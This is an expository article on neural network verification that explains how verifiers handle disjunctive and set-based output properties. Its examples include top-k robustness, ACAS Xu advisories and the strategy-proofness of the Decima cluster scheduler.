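# Verifying disjunctive and set-based properties of neural network outputs

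## What a neural network verifier checks

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries, and the set is usually infinite. Researchers have applied verification to networks that issue collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, estimate the remaining life of mechanical parts, classify images and choose the next job for a computing cluster. The requirement often concerns several outputs at once. The outputs that violate it then form a union of regions, which verifiers usually rule out one by one.

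### Precondition, postcondition and query

A feed-forward network is a function from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ, called the activation function, to each resulting number. The layer's output is therefore σ(W·x + b), and the unit that computes one number in it is a neuron. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network is then an ordinary formula, though possibly one with millions of constants.

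The requirement has two parts. The *precondition* is a constraint that defines which inputs to consider. For an image classifier, it might admit every image in which each pixel differs by at most some small ε from the corresponding pixel of a particular photograph. The *postcondition* is a constraint that the outputs must satisfy for every such input, for instance that the correct label still has the highest score. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) writes the property as an implication, φ_in → φ_out, meaning that if the input satisfies the precondition, the output satisfies the postcondition.

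Verifiers work with the negation of this property. The outputs that violate the postcondition form the *unsafe output set*, and a *counterexample* is an input that satisfies the precondition but produces an unsafe output. A counterexample exists if three constraints can hold together: the input satisfies the precondition, the network computes the output from that input, and the output lies in the unsafe set. If the constraints have no common solution, the property holds. Otherwise, any solution shows how it fails. A *query* is a request to check whether any allowed input produces an output in a given unsafe region. Specifications in the field's annual competition also describe counterexamples, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

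*ARENA*, by Zhong, Ta and Khoo, gives the example of a small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and three outputs, y1, y2 and y3, which are the scores of three labels. The property is that y1 is always the largest, so the postcondition is y1 − y2 > 0 and y1 − y3 > 0. An output is unsafe if y1 − y2 ≤ 0 or y1 − y3 ≤ 0, and each of these two alternatives is called a *disjunct*. A first analysis places y1 in [0.8, 4.8] and both y2 and y3 in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap between 0.8 and 2, so they are not enough to determine whether y2 or y3 can equal or exceed y1.

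The derivation in the paper's appendix implies that y1 = x1 + x2 + 2.8 and y2 = max(0, x1 − x2). These formulas are short enough that a few lines of algebra show y1 − y2 never falls below 0.8, so the disjunct y1 − y2 ≤ 0 is impossible. The example is useful for comparing how close different methods come to 0.8, since they must also work on networks far too large for anyone to inspect.

### Why the ReLU leads to a search over cases

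Without activation functions, a network would compute a linear function plus a constant, and linear programming would answer the query. (Linear programming finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and solvers do it efficiently even with many variables.) ReLUs make the network nonlinear, but each one is linear on either side of zero, returning positive inputs unchanged and mapping negative inputs to zero. If the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is linear on that portion of the input space, and linear programming applies again. An exact check therefore searches over these choices of sign, and k undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^k combinations.

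Often, many of the ReLUs need no case split. In the example, the ReLU of y1 receives a value between 0.8 and 4.8, which is positive for every allowed input, so the verifier does not need to split on it. The ReLU of y2 receives x1 − x2, which ranges from −2 to 2 and so can be negative or positive. Verification researchers call such a neuron *unstable*. Good bounds on the ReLU inputs therefore reduce the number of cases the verifier may have to search.

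Verification can still be intractable in the worst case. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in ACAS Xu, the field's best-known benchmark, have only 300 neurons each, but that allows up to 2^300, or roughly 10^90, combinations of active and inactive neurons. A method that is fast on every query is unlikely to exist. One benchmark set that Ladner and colleagues describe, proposed by Edoardo Manino, turns random Boolean formulas into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. An allowed input can reach the unsafe set exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that answered every query quickly would therefore also quickly decide whether any formula of this kind can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

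### Enclosing the outputs

Most verifiers therefore delay the search as long as they can by computing an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every output the network can produce and is easier to handle than the exact set of outputs. The simplified description of the network or its values used to compute this set is called an *abstraction*. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither do the real outputs, and the proof is complete. If the two sets do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of values that the network never produces.

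Interval bounds are the simplest kind. The verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it adds the smallest possible values of the terms to get the lower limit and the largest to get the upper limit. At a ReLU, it replaces negative limits with zero. This is very fast, but it discards all information about how neurons depend on one another. In the example, subtracting the largest value of y2 from the smallest value of y1 gives y1 − y2 ≥ 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. But y1 reaches 0.8 only when both inputs are −1, where y2 is 0, and y2 reaches 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, where y1 is 2.8. No single input produces both extremes, so y1 − y2 never reaches −1.2.

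DeepPoly, CROWN and their descendants use linear bounds, which keep some of this dependence. Besides its interval, each neuron has a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on its value. For an unstable ReLU with input x between l and u, the upper bound is the line u(x − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. A simple choice for the lower bound is 0 or x. To bound an output, the verifier substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For y2, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper bound is y2 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. Subtracting this from y1 gives y1 − y2 ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1.8, which has a minimum of −0.2 when both inputs are −1. This is a large improvement on −1.2, but it isn't enough for a proof. Zhong and colleagues also obtain −0.2 for y1 − y3, so this first attempt at the property is inconclusive on both disjuncts.

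Linear programming over a relaxed network uses the same kind of linear bounds, but applies them all at once. For each unstable ReLU it keeps three inequalities, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), which together enclose the graph of the function in a triangle. A solver then minimises y1 − y2 subject to the inequalities of every neuron, so the verifier doesn't have to choose one lower line per neuron in advance. The solver must run once for each quantity of interest. On deeper networks this often gives tighter results than back-substitution. Here it gives −0.2 again, because the minimum lies on the upper edge of the triangle, which the linear bounds had already used. Even when the bound is no tighter, linear programming lets the verifier add further constraints, including the assumption that the output is unsafe, and work out their consequences.

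The solver also returns the point where it found the minimum, x1 = x2 = −1, with y1 = 0.8 and y2 = 1. These values would violate the property, but on that input the real network gives y2 = 0, with y1 well above it. The point is a *spurious counterexample*, a violation in the abstraction that does not occur in the network. It arises from the gap between the triangle and the true ReLU, which is one unit high at x1 − x2 = 0.

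Tightening an abstraction after such a failure is called *refinement*. DeepSRGR, the 2021 tool on which ARENA builds, starts by assuming that the suspected violation is real. It adds y1 − y2 ≤ 0 to the linear program and computes the smallest and largest values that each input, and the number entering each unstable ReLU, could then have. In the example, the assumption confines x1 to [−1, −0.6] and x2 to roughly [−1, −0.87], so x1 − x2 must lie between about −0.13 and 0.4. The triangle over this shorter range is much smaller. When DeepSRGR recomputes the linear bounds inside it, Zhong and colleagues report, the lower bound on y1 − y2 rises to 0.7. This contradicts the assumption that y1 − y2 ≤ 0, so the suspected region contains no real input and the tool can discard the disjunct. If no contradiction had appeared, DeepSRGR would have repeated the cycle, by default up to five times, before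 stopping without an answer.

### Exact search

Exact methods represent the ReLU without approximation. One such method is mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It gives each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and adds the constraints y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a) to y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. These constraints force y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly, and the solver searches over the values of a. Other exact tools use SMT solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Both approaches scale poorly to large networks and benefit from tight bounds l and u on each ReLU's input, which is one reason exact tools compute linear bounds first.

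Branch and bound computes fast, approximate bounds and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds fail. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. An approximate verifier first computes a lower bound on how far the outputs stay from violating the property. If the bound is positive, this part of the problem is verified. If it is negative, the verifier runs the reported counterexample through the real network. A genuine counterexample refutes the property and ends the whole run. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into one half where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, and repeats the process on each half. The ReLU is linear within each half and needs no approximation there, so the bounds improve.

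The three-output network needs a single split for y2. Where x1 − x2 is positive, y2 equals x1 − x2, so y1 − y2 is 2x2 + 2.8, which is at least 0.8. Where x1 − x2 is negative, y2 is 0, so y1 − y2 equals y1, which is also at least 0.8. (This calculation follows directly from the two formulas; ARENA uses a different method.) In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, the loop instead ends by finding a real violation. The whole problem has a bound of −2.1 and a spurious counterexample, and both halves also give negative bounds and spurious counterexamples. Of the four quarters, two are proved, one has a bound of −0.3 and another spurious counterexample, and the last has a bound of −1.4 and contains an input that violates the property.

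Some verifiers divide the range of an input instead of splitting on a neuron. This works well when the network has few inputs, as with the ACAS Xu networks, which have five.

### Soundness, completeness and present-day tools

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. König (2025) distinguishes the two in essentially this way in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, but usage varies. In their proof that branch and bound is complete, Zhang and colleagues use "complete" to mean that every reported violation is real, and they treat termination separately. Interval bounds, linear bounds and linear programming over triangles are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound over ReLUs is both sound and complete, because a network has finitely many neurons and the problem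 becomes linear once all of them have been split, if not sooner.

In practice, a complete verifier can run out of time before it decides a query. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on 60,000 robustness queries for six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It left 2,994 queries undecided, about 5% overall and 14% for one of the classifiers.

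Soundness is a property of an algorithm, and a program that implements it can still have bugs and rounding errors. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, ranging from one case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a newcomer whose developer reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. One entrant, SobolBox, is unsound by design. It searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and may report a proof when the extremes it has found stay out of the unsafe set. Its enclosure underestimates the set of possible outputs, so it can miss a violation.

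The best tools of 2026 combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, one of these tools, came first in the regular track of the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. It had also ranked first a year earlier, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Other current entrants enclose the outputs in geometric shapes such as zonotopes and star sets. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from Boolean satisfiability solvers, to guide its case splits.

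## Properties that speak about sets of outputs

The postcondition of the three-output network required both y1 > y2 and y1 > y3, so its unsafe set had two disjuncts. If the postcondition required only that y1 exceed y2 or y3, an output would be unsafe only when both y1 ≤ y2 and y1 ≤ y3, and a single query could contain both inequalities.

### Every member or some member

De Morgan's laws cover both situations. The negation of "A and B" is "not A, or not B", and the negation of "A or B" is "not A, and not B". Let P(i) be a requirement on output i, and write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not".

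- Every output in a set must satisfy P: the postcondition is P(1) ∧ P(2) ∧ …, and the unsafe set is ¬P(1) ∨ ¬P(2) ∨ …
- Some output in the set must satisfy P: the postcondition is P(1) ∨ P(2) ∨ …, and the unsafe set is ¬P(1) ∧ ¬P(2) ∧ …

The verifier has one region to rule out when the requirement uses "or" and several when it uses "and", and the two cases are easy to confuse.

A linear inequality between outputs divides the output space into two half-spaces, one of which is unsafe. If an unsafe output must satisfy several inequalities together, the unsafe set is the overlap of their half-spaces. This overlap is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and a single linear program can handle all the inequalities. A union of half-spaces is usually not convex. In the three-output example, the scores (1, 2, −2) and (1, −2, 2) are both unsafe, since y2 is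 largest in the first and y3 in the second. Their midpoint, (1, 0, 0), is safe because y1 is largest.

Many requirements combine "and" with "or". Wu and colleagues call a postcondition simple if it is a list of linear inequalities joined by "or", because its unsafe set is then a single conjunction. They build richer postconditions by requiring several simple ones at once. The unsafe set is then a disjunction of conjunctions, and its size depends on the number of disjuncts and the number of inequalities in each.

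The table gives both numbers for five common requirements on n outputs. S is a set of s outputs, one output "beats" another if its score is strictly higher, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of m things.

| Requirement | An output is unsafe if | Disjuncts | Inequalities in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output t beats all others | some rival scores at least as high as t | n − 1 | 1 |
| Every output in S beats every output outside S | some outside output scores at least as high as some member of S | s × (n − s) | 1 |
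| The winner belongs to S | some outside output scores at least as high as every member of S | n − s | s |
| Label t is among the top k | some k rivals all score at least as high as t | C(n − 1, k) | k |
| At most r outputs exceed a limit | some r + 1 outputs all exceed it | C(n, r + 1) | r + 1 |

### One winner or a leading group

A classifier is locally robust at an input if its top label stays the same for every input within a distance ε of it. With n classes, that label must score higher than each of the n − 1 others, so there are 9 disjuncts for ten classes and 99 for CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes.

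A related property requires the set of k highest-scoring labels to stay the same, though their order may change. Every label in the set must beat every label outside it, which gives one disjunct per pair, or 3 × 7 = 21 for the top three of ten labels and 5 × 95 = 475 for the top five of 100. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) call this top-k robustness in *Relaxing Local Robustness* and point out that it does not follow from ordinary robustness. A network may score one label well above the rest while the second and third labels nearly tie. A small change to the input can then swap those two, which changes the top pair even though the top label is robust.

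Leino and Fredrikson defined relaxed top-K robustness, a weaker property than ordinary robustness, because some images have more than one defensible label. It requires the top-k group to stay fixed for only *some* k between 1 and K. The specification changes a great deal depending on whether k can vary between perturbed inputs. Their printed definition allows this, so one nearby input might preserve only the top label and another only the top pair. An output is then unsafe only if it breaks the requirement at every k. For ten classes and K = 3, the unsafe condition is a conjunction of three disjunctions with 9, 16 and 21 terms, which expands to as many as 3,024 disjuncts.

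Their proof establishes a stronger property, in which one k works for the whole neighbourhood. A verifier can test this as three separate properties, with 9, 16 and 21 disjuncts, and stop as soon as one holds. Leino and Fredrikson avoid even these tests. For each label j in the group and each label i outside it, they compute an upper bound K_ji on how fast the difference between the two scores can change as the input moves. The margin is f_j(x) − f_i(x) − ε·K_ji, where f_j(x) is the score of label j on the original input x. If the smallest margin over all pairs is positive, no pair can swap places within distance ε of x. The bound may be loose, so a negative margin does not prove that a pair can swap, and the network then returns no answer.

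The relaxed version was tested on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that each carry one of ten land-use labels. With networks trained for the purpose, the share of test images with a certified and correct answer was 74.9% under ordinary robustness and 90.8% under the relaxed version with K = 3. Part of that gain arises because the relaxed score counts an answer as correct if the true label is anywhere in the certified group. Still, the extra certificates make sense. The ordinary network could not certify 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed one certified 72% of these, often with a group such as "highway" and "annual crop" for a road through a field.

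### A winner from an allowed set

Some properties hold whenever the highest-scoring output belongs to a set S of acceptable outputs. For this, every output outside S must score lower than some member of S. The negation is that some output outside S scores at least as high as every member of S. It has one disjunct per outside output, and each disjunct is a conjunction of comparisons with all the members of S. The disjuncts don't need to compare the outside outputs with one another, because a single outside output that scores at least as high as all of S already violates the property.

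Aircraft collision avoidance provides a real case. The ACAS Xu networks, on which Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested an early SMT solver in *Reluplex* (2017), choose among five advisories: hard left, left, clear of conflict, right and hard right. In *DeepSafe* (2017), Gopinath, Katz and colleagues studied a property that Leino and Fredrikson later took up, under which small input changes may move the advisory by at most one step. Suppose that the allowed pair is "left" and "hard left", and that the highest score wins. The unsafe set is then:

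(clear ≥ left ∧ clear ≥ hard left) ∨ (right ≥ left ∧ right ≥ hard left) ∨ (hard right ≥ left ∧ hard right ≥ hard left)

There are three disjuncts of two inequalities, compared with four disjuncts of one inequality if the advisory could not change at all.

Leino and Fredrikson express the one-step rule through what they call affinity robustness, which requires some top-k group of labels to stay fixed and to lie inside an allowed set. A proof of affinity robustness also proves the allowed-set property, but the converse does not hold. For example, if labels a and b are allowed and c is not, and the order is a, c, b at one input and b, c, a at another, the top label is allowed both times. Affinity robustness still fails, because the top label changes and the top pair includes c.

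*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) uses a series of allowed sets to grade unsafe outputs. In one example, a robot reads road signs, and interval bounds put the score for "stop" in [1, 3] and the score for "yield" in [2, 4], so the verifier cannot determine which is higher. It can still discard every sign whose upper bound is no higher than another sign's lower bound. If only "stop" and "yield" remain, the predicted sign must be one of the two. An analyst who has grouped both as safety-critical signs then has a proof that the predicted sign is safety-critical, without further splitting.

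They also ran α,β-CROWN on 50 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at each of two perturbation sizes. The strictest property required the exact class, a looser one accepted confusion within categories such as mammals, and the loosest only separated animals from vehicles. For a picture of a cat, the exact property has nine disjuncts of one inequality each. The loosest has four, one per vehicle, each with six inequalities because the vehicle must score at least as high as all six animals. Every output that violates the loosest property also violates the exact one, so the loosest has a smaller unsafe set. At the larger perturbation, 2/255 per pixel value, the exact property held for 27 images and failed for 11, and verification timed out on 12. Of those other 23 images, 18 satisfied the loosest property, one violated it and four timed out.

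The same idea works for outputs that are not classes. In a simulated task where a robot follows a person, Marzari and colleagues set strict and relaxed limits on the robot's forward and turning speeds. In a scene where the person walks towards the robot, a bright patch on the camera image, noise over the whole input and a partly dead sensor all broke the strict limits, but only the dead sensor also broke the relaxed ones. A single safe-or-unsafe test would have rated all three disturbances the same.

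The quality of these grades depends on how the classes are grouped. Marzari and colleagues accept that the grouping reflects the analyst's judgement. Their CIFAR-10 hierarchy places "horse" among both the mammals and the land vehicles, so misclassifying a truck as a horse counts as a tolerable error at the middle level.

### Requirements that count

Top-k accuracy, a common measure in image classification, counts a prediction as correct if the true label has one of the k highest scores. The matching verification property requires the true label to stay in the top k. It fails when k or more other classes score at least as high as the true label, so the unsafe set has one disjunct for each choice of k other classes. For ten classes and k = 3, there are C(9, 3) = 84 disjuncts, each with three inequalities.

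At k = 1 this is ordinary robustness, with nine disjuncts. The count rises to 126 at k = 4 and k = 5, then falls back to nine at k = 8. At k = 9 the true label only has to beat at least one rival, so the unsafe set is a single conjunction of nine inequalities. With 100 classes and k = 5, there are about 71.5 million disjuncts, against 475 for keeping the same top-five group, so a requirement that is easier for a network to meet can still need far more disjuncts to describe its unsafe set.

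Jia and colleagues certified this property in 2020 with a statistical guarantee. Leino and Fredrikson raise a different objection, that checking the property requires the true label, which is known for a test set but not for a new image in use. This is why relaxed top-K robustness refers only to the network's own ranking.

Counting also appears when each output has its own threshold. Many EuroSAT images show several land uses, and a multi-label network would report every label whose score passes its threshold. If the reported labels must stay the same, the property fails when any of the n outputs crosses its threshold, which gives n disjuncts. If a network has 20 alarm outputs and at most two may sound together, the property fails when any three sound, which gives C(20, 3) = 1,140 disjuncts. There are 20 disjuncts if no alarm may sound, and one if up to 19 may.

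Networks that label every pixel produce the most disjuncts. Suppose a 64 × 64 image has ten possible classes per pixel. If every pixel must keep its class, any of nine other classes could outscore the original at each of the 4,096 pixels, which gives 36,864 disjuncts. If up to two pixels may change, each disjunct specifies three pixels and a class that outscores the original at each, which gives about 8.3 trillion disjuncts. Listing them all is impractical, so an exact encoding has to express the number of changed pixels in some other way.

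### Decima, a scheduler that scores stages

Much of the work on multi-disjunct abstraction uses a specification that comes from scheduling in computing clusters. Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data, divides a job into stages. Each stage contains many tasks that run the same code on different pieces of the data, and some stages need the results of others. A stage is ready when the stages it depends on have finished and it still has tasks waiting. The scheduler chooses which ready stage gets the free processors next.

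*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents Decima, a scheduler trained to make this choice by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. During training, Decima was penalised for the time that jobs spent in a simulated cluster. On a real 25-node cluster, Decima cut the average job completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules.

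Decima is a graph neural network, which means that its input is a graph and it applies the same small networks at every node. Each node is a stage, with a list of features x_v that includes the number of remaining tasks and their average duration. Starting from the stages with no successors, Decima computes a vector for each node, its node embedding:

e_v = g(Σ f(e_u)) + x_v

The sum runs over the stages u that come directly after v, and f and g are small neural networks. A stage's embedding can therefore reflect all the work that comes after it. Decima then combines the embeddings of each job into one vector, and those of all jobs into a vector for the whole cluster. A single score function uses a stage's embedding and the job and cluster vectors to compute the stage's priority, which is one number.

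In the original design, Decima turns these priorities into probabilities and draws the next stage at random, so higher-priority stages are more likely to be picked. Wu and colleagues analyse a version that always picks the stage with the highest priority. A proof about their version shows which stages cannot rank first, but the original design could still pick a lower-ranked stage.

### Strategy-proofness in a single step

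A scheduler is strategy-proof if users cannot gain by misreporting what their jobs need. Simple rules such as first-in-first-out have this property by design, according to Wu and colleagues, but nothing in Decima's training guarantees it. Their Definition 7.1 expresses one form of strategy-proofness as a verification property. It starts from a concrete set of jobs for which the scheduler picks a stage from another user's job rather than from job A, and concerns what could happen if A's owner overstated A's work.

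Let A also stand for the ready stages of that job and B for the ready stages of all other jobs. A stage i in A has a true total duration d_i and a true number of tasks t_i, and the user reports d′_i and t′_i instead. The precondition is that, for every i in A:

d_i ≤ d′_i ≤ α_d·d_i,  t_i ≤ t′_i ≤ α_t·t_i,  d′_i / t′_i ≥ d_i / t_i

The constants α_d and α_t limit how much the reported values can be inflated, and Wu and colleagues set both to 20 in their main single-step tests. The last inequality keeps the reported average task duration from falling below the true average. For example, a stage with 10 tasks and 50 seconds of total work could be reported as having 200 tasks and 1,000 seconds, but not 200 tasks and 500 seconds, because the average would drop from 5 seconds to 2.5. The true average is a known constant, so this inequality is linear too. The dependency graph and all other features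 do not change.

Write p′_i for the score of stage i after the lie. The scores in B also need a prime, because a change to one job alters the cluster summary that goes into every score. The postcondition is that no stage of A beats all the stages of B:

⋀_{i∈A} ¬ ⋀_{j∈B} (p′_i > p′_j)

The large ∧ means "for every". De Morgan's law removes the outer negation and gives the unsafe set:

⋁_{i∈A} ⋀_{j∈B} (p′_i > p′_j)

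Suppose that job A has four ready stages with scores a1 to a4, and that the other jobs have six with scores b1 to b6. Written out, the unsafe set is:

(a1 > b1 ∧ a1 > b2 ∧ a1 > b3 ∧ a1 > b4 ∧ a1 > b5 ∧ a1 > b6)
∨ (a2 > b1 ∧ a2 > b2 ∧ a2 > b3 ∧ a2 > b4 ∧ a2 > b5 ∧ a2 > b6)
∨ (a3 > b1 ∧ a3 > b2 ∧ a3 > b3 ∧ a3 > b4 ∧ a3 > b5 ∧ a3 > b6)
∨ (a4 > b1 ∧ a4 > b2 ∧ a4 > b3 ∧ a4 > b4 ∧ a4 > b5 ∧ a4 > b6)

This gives four disjuncts of six inequalities each. It is the allowed-set form, with B as the allowed set, except that a tie now counts as safe. The "or" arises because every stage of A must lose, and the "and" because losing to any one stage of B is enough. If A had only one ready stage, a single query would be enough, but A had four or more ready stages in 92 of the 298 cases that Wu and colleagues tested.

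Adversarial robustness would require the scheduler's choice to stay the same. The stage it originally picked would have to beat the other nine, which gives nine disjuncts of one inequality each. Strategy-proofness lets the choice change, so if the lie makes the cluster look busier and the scheduler switches from Bob's job to Carol's, robustness fails, but strategy-proofness holds because the liar has gained nothing. Robustness over the same inputs would imply strategy-proofness, because the original choice belonged to somebody else, but the converse is false. Robustness properties also mostly concern small input changes in any direction, while here the reported values can only increase, by up to a factor of 20.

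The definition is narrower than its name suggests. It does not rule out lies that delay Bob without moving the liar ahead. It also covers only the next decision, so ruling out a lie that helps the user two decisions later would require a property over sequences. Its largest gap is probably that it covers only overstatement. Mao and colleagues found that Decima gets part of its speed by finishing short jobs early, which makes understating a job's work the more obvious lie to try. A scheduler could reward that lie and still satisfy Definition 7.1.

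## Why disjunctions are expensive and how they are encoded exactly

### One query per disjunct

When job A has four ready stages, the unsafe set for strategy-proofness has four disjuncts. Verifiers usually split such a set into four queries that share the same network and precondition but have different unsafe regions. The split is exact because an output lies in the union exactly when it lies in at least one disjunct. If none of the four queries has a solution, the property holds.

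The number of queries grows linearly with the number of disjuncts, but each query may need its own exponential search. With m disjuncts and k undecided ReLUs, an exact check may have to examine up to m·2^k cases. Proving robustness for one CIFAR-100 image takes 99 queries, so even at one minute per query the proof takes 99 minutes.

Finding a violation often takes less computation than proving the property, because the verifier can stop at the first reachable disjunct instead of refuting them all. If v of the m disjuncts are reachable and the verifier tries them in random order, it needs (m + 1)/(v + 1) queries on average to find a violation. For 99 disjuncts, that is 50 queries if one is reachable and 10 if nine are. Starting with the most likely violation, such as the label with the second-highest score, can shorten the search further.

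Time limits also hinder proving a property more than finding a violation. One undecided query leaves the whole property undecided, unless another query finds a violation. If each of 99 queries had an independent 1% chance of timing out, about 63% of true properties would remain unproved. The real figure is probably lower, since queries about the same network and input tend to be hard or easy together.

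These queries repeat much of the same work, because bounds that follow from the precondition and the weights alone don't depend on the disjunct. In the three-output network, the verifier computes that x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 2 when it checks y2, and again when it checks y3. Two searches may also split on the same hidden ReLUs. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an SMT-style verifier and lists incremental solving, which adds and removes constraints between similar queries, among the plans for later versions.

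Other results are valid for only one disjunct. DeepSRGR narrowed x1 to [−1, −0.6] by assuming that y1 ≤ y2. Inputs where y1 ≤ y3 may lie outside that range, so the tool has to discard it before the next query.

### Expanding nested formulas

Query formats often lack disjunction altogether, according to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a documentation page for a language in which users write requirements at a higher level. A tool that accepts only conjunctions needs the unsafe set as a flat list of disjuncts, each a conjunction of inequalities. If the original formula mixes "and" with "or", the distributive law produces this list:

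(a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) = (a ∧ c) ∨ (a ∧ d) ∨ (b ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ d)

Each disjunct in the flat list contains one alternative from each clause, so m clauses of k alternatives give up to k^m disjuncts of m inequalities each. For example, suppose a system has ten backup channels, each with three limits, and at least one channel must stay within all its limits. An output is unsafe if every channel breaks at least one limit. The nested formula for unsafe outputs contains 30 inequalities, while the flat list has 59,049 disjuncts and 590,490 inequalities. A preprocessor may be able to delete some disjuncts because their inequalities contradict each other, but such contradictions aren't guaranteed.

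*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) explains how Vehicle translates a requirement. If the requirement must hold for every input, the compiler negates it, then pushes the negation inwards until it reaches the comparisons, so "not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3)" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". The result is a list of queries with an implicit "or" between them. Vehicle compiled all ten properties in the ACAS Xu specification into 42 queries in about half a second.

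The translation therefore takes little time, at least for specifications like this one. Daggitt and colleagues leave the exponential growth in the number of queries caused by disjunctions out of their estimate of compilation time, because solving that many queries would take far longer than writing them.

Some disjunctions are easy to overlook. Two vectors differ if at least one pair of corresponding entries differs, so a single "not equal" between two 784-pixel images expands into 784 alternatives. Each alternative is itself a disjunction, since two numbers differ if one is smaller or larger than the other. A disjunction can also force the compiler to translate one specification into separate queries. For example, if a specification allows v = x or v = x + 2, where x is a network input and v is the user's own variable, the compiler has to eliminate v differently in each case.

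### Why a linear program cannot take an "or"

Expansion would be unnecessary if linear programming could use the nested formula directly. The obstacle is that a linear program requires all its inequalities to hold together, and the points that satisfy them always form a convex set. If p and q both satisfy a·y ≤ c, then so does every mixture λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1, because

a·(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λ(a·p) + (1 − λ)(a·q) ≤ c

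A union of half-spaces is usually not convex, so any list of linear inequalities that admits the whole union also admits safe outputs.

For the three-output property, the two leads g1 = y1 − y2 and g2 = y1 − y3 can be plotted as coordinates in a plane. The output is safe only where both are positive. Every safe point lies between two unsafe ones; for example, (1, 1) is the midpoint of (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The smallest convex set that contains the unsafe region is therefore the whole plane, so including it in the linear program adds no constraint. Known bounds on the outputs make this set smaller, and methods based on convex hulls use them.

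A linear program can still minimise g1 and g2 separately, and for an "or" that is enough. The property holds if the smaller of g1 and g2 is positive for every input. To find the worst case, the verifier can take the minimum over inputs and over disjuncts in either order:

min over x of min(g1, g2) = min(min over x of g1, min over x of g2)

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much a convex enclosure can overestimate a disjunctive set. The classifier had two ordinary labels, with scores y0 and y1, and a third score y2 for inputs unlike the training data. Kotha, Brix and colleagues used 40 linear inequalities to enclose all the inputs for which y0 or y1 exceeds y2. Because this set isn't convex, the enclosed volume was about 1.47 times the true volume even when mixed-integer programming computed each inequality exactly, which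 took 1,562 seconds. With approximate bounds the ratio was 4.39, but dividing the input space into four parts and enclosing each separately reduced it to 1.14 in 12 seconds.

### Refuting an "and" by weighting its conditions

A conjunction, by contrast, fits easily into a linear program, but bounding its conditions separately may not be enough to refute it. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two outputs, y1 = x and y2 = −x, and call an output unsafe if both are at least 0.5. Each condition can be met alone, y1 ≥ 0.5 at x = 1 and y2 ≥ 0.5 at x = −1. Both outputs range over [−1, 1], so a verifier that uses only these ranges can't exclude an output such as (0.7, 0.7), even though no x produces it.

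The average of y1 and y2 is always 0. If both outputs were at least 0.5, their average would be at least 0.5 too, so no input is unsafe. The verifier can prove this without a case split.

The argument also works with some unequal weights. With weight w on y1 and 1 − w on y2, the weighted average is (2w − 1)x, and its maximum over the allowed inputs is |2w − 1|. This is below 0.5 for any w strictly between 0.25 and 0.75, so any such w gives a proof. At w = 0 or w = 1, the average is one of the outputs alone, and the proof fails.

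In general, the verifier can write each condition of the conjunction as h_i(y) ≤ 0 and give it a weight γ_i ≥ 0. The sum Σ γ_i·h_i(y) is then zero or negative for every unsafe output, so showing that it is positive for every allowed input refutes the conjunction. Safety requires the largest h_i to be positive at every input, but which h_i is positive may vary with the input. Minimising each h_i separately over the inputs before taking the largest can therefore fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

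Each disjunct of strategy-proofness has this form. To refute the one in which a1 beats b1 to b6, it is enough to find six non-negative weights that add up to 1 such that a1 never exceeds the weighted average of the b scores. No single b stage has to beat a1 for all reported values, so b1 may beat it for some values and b4 for others.

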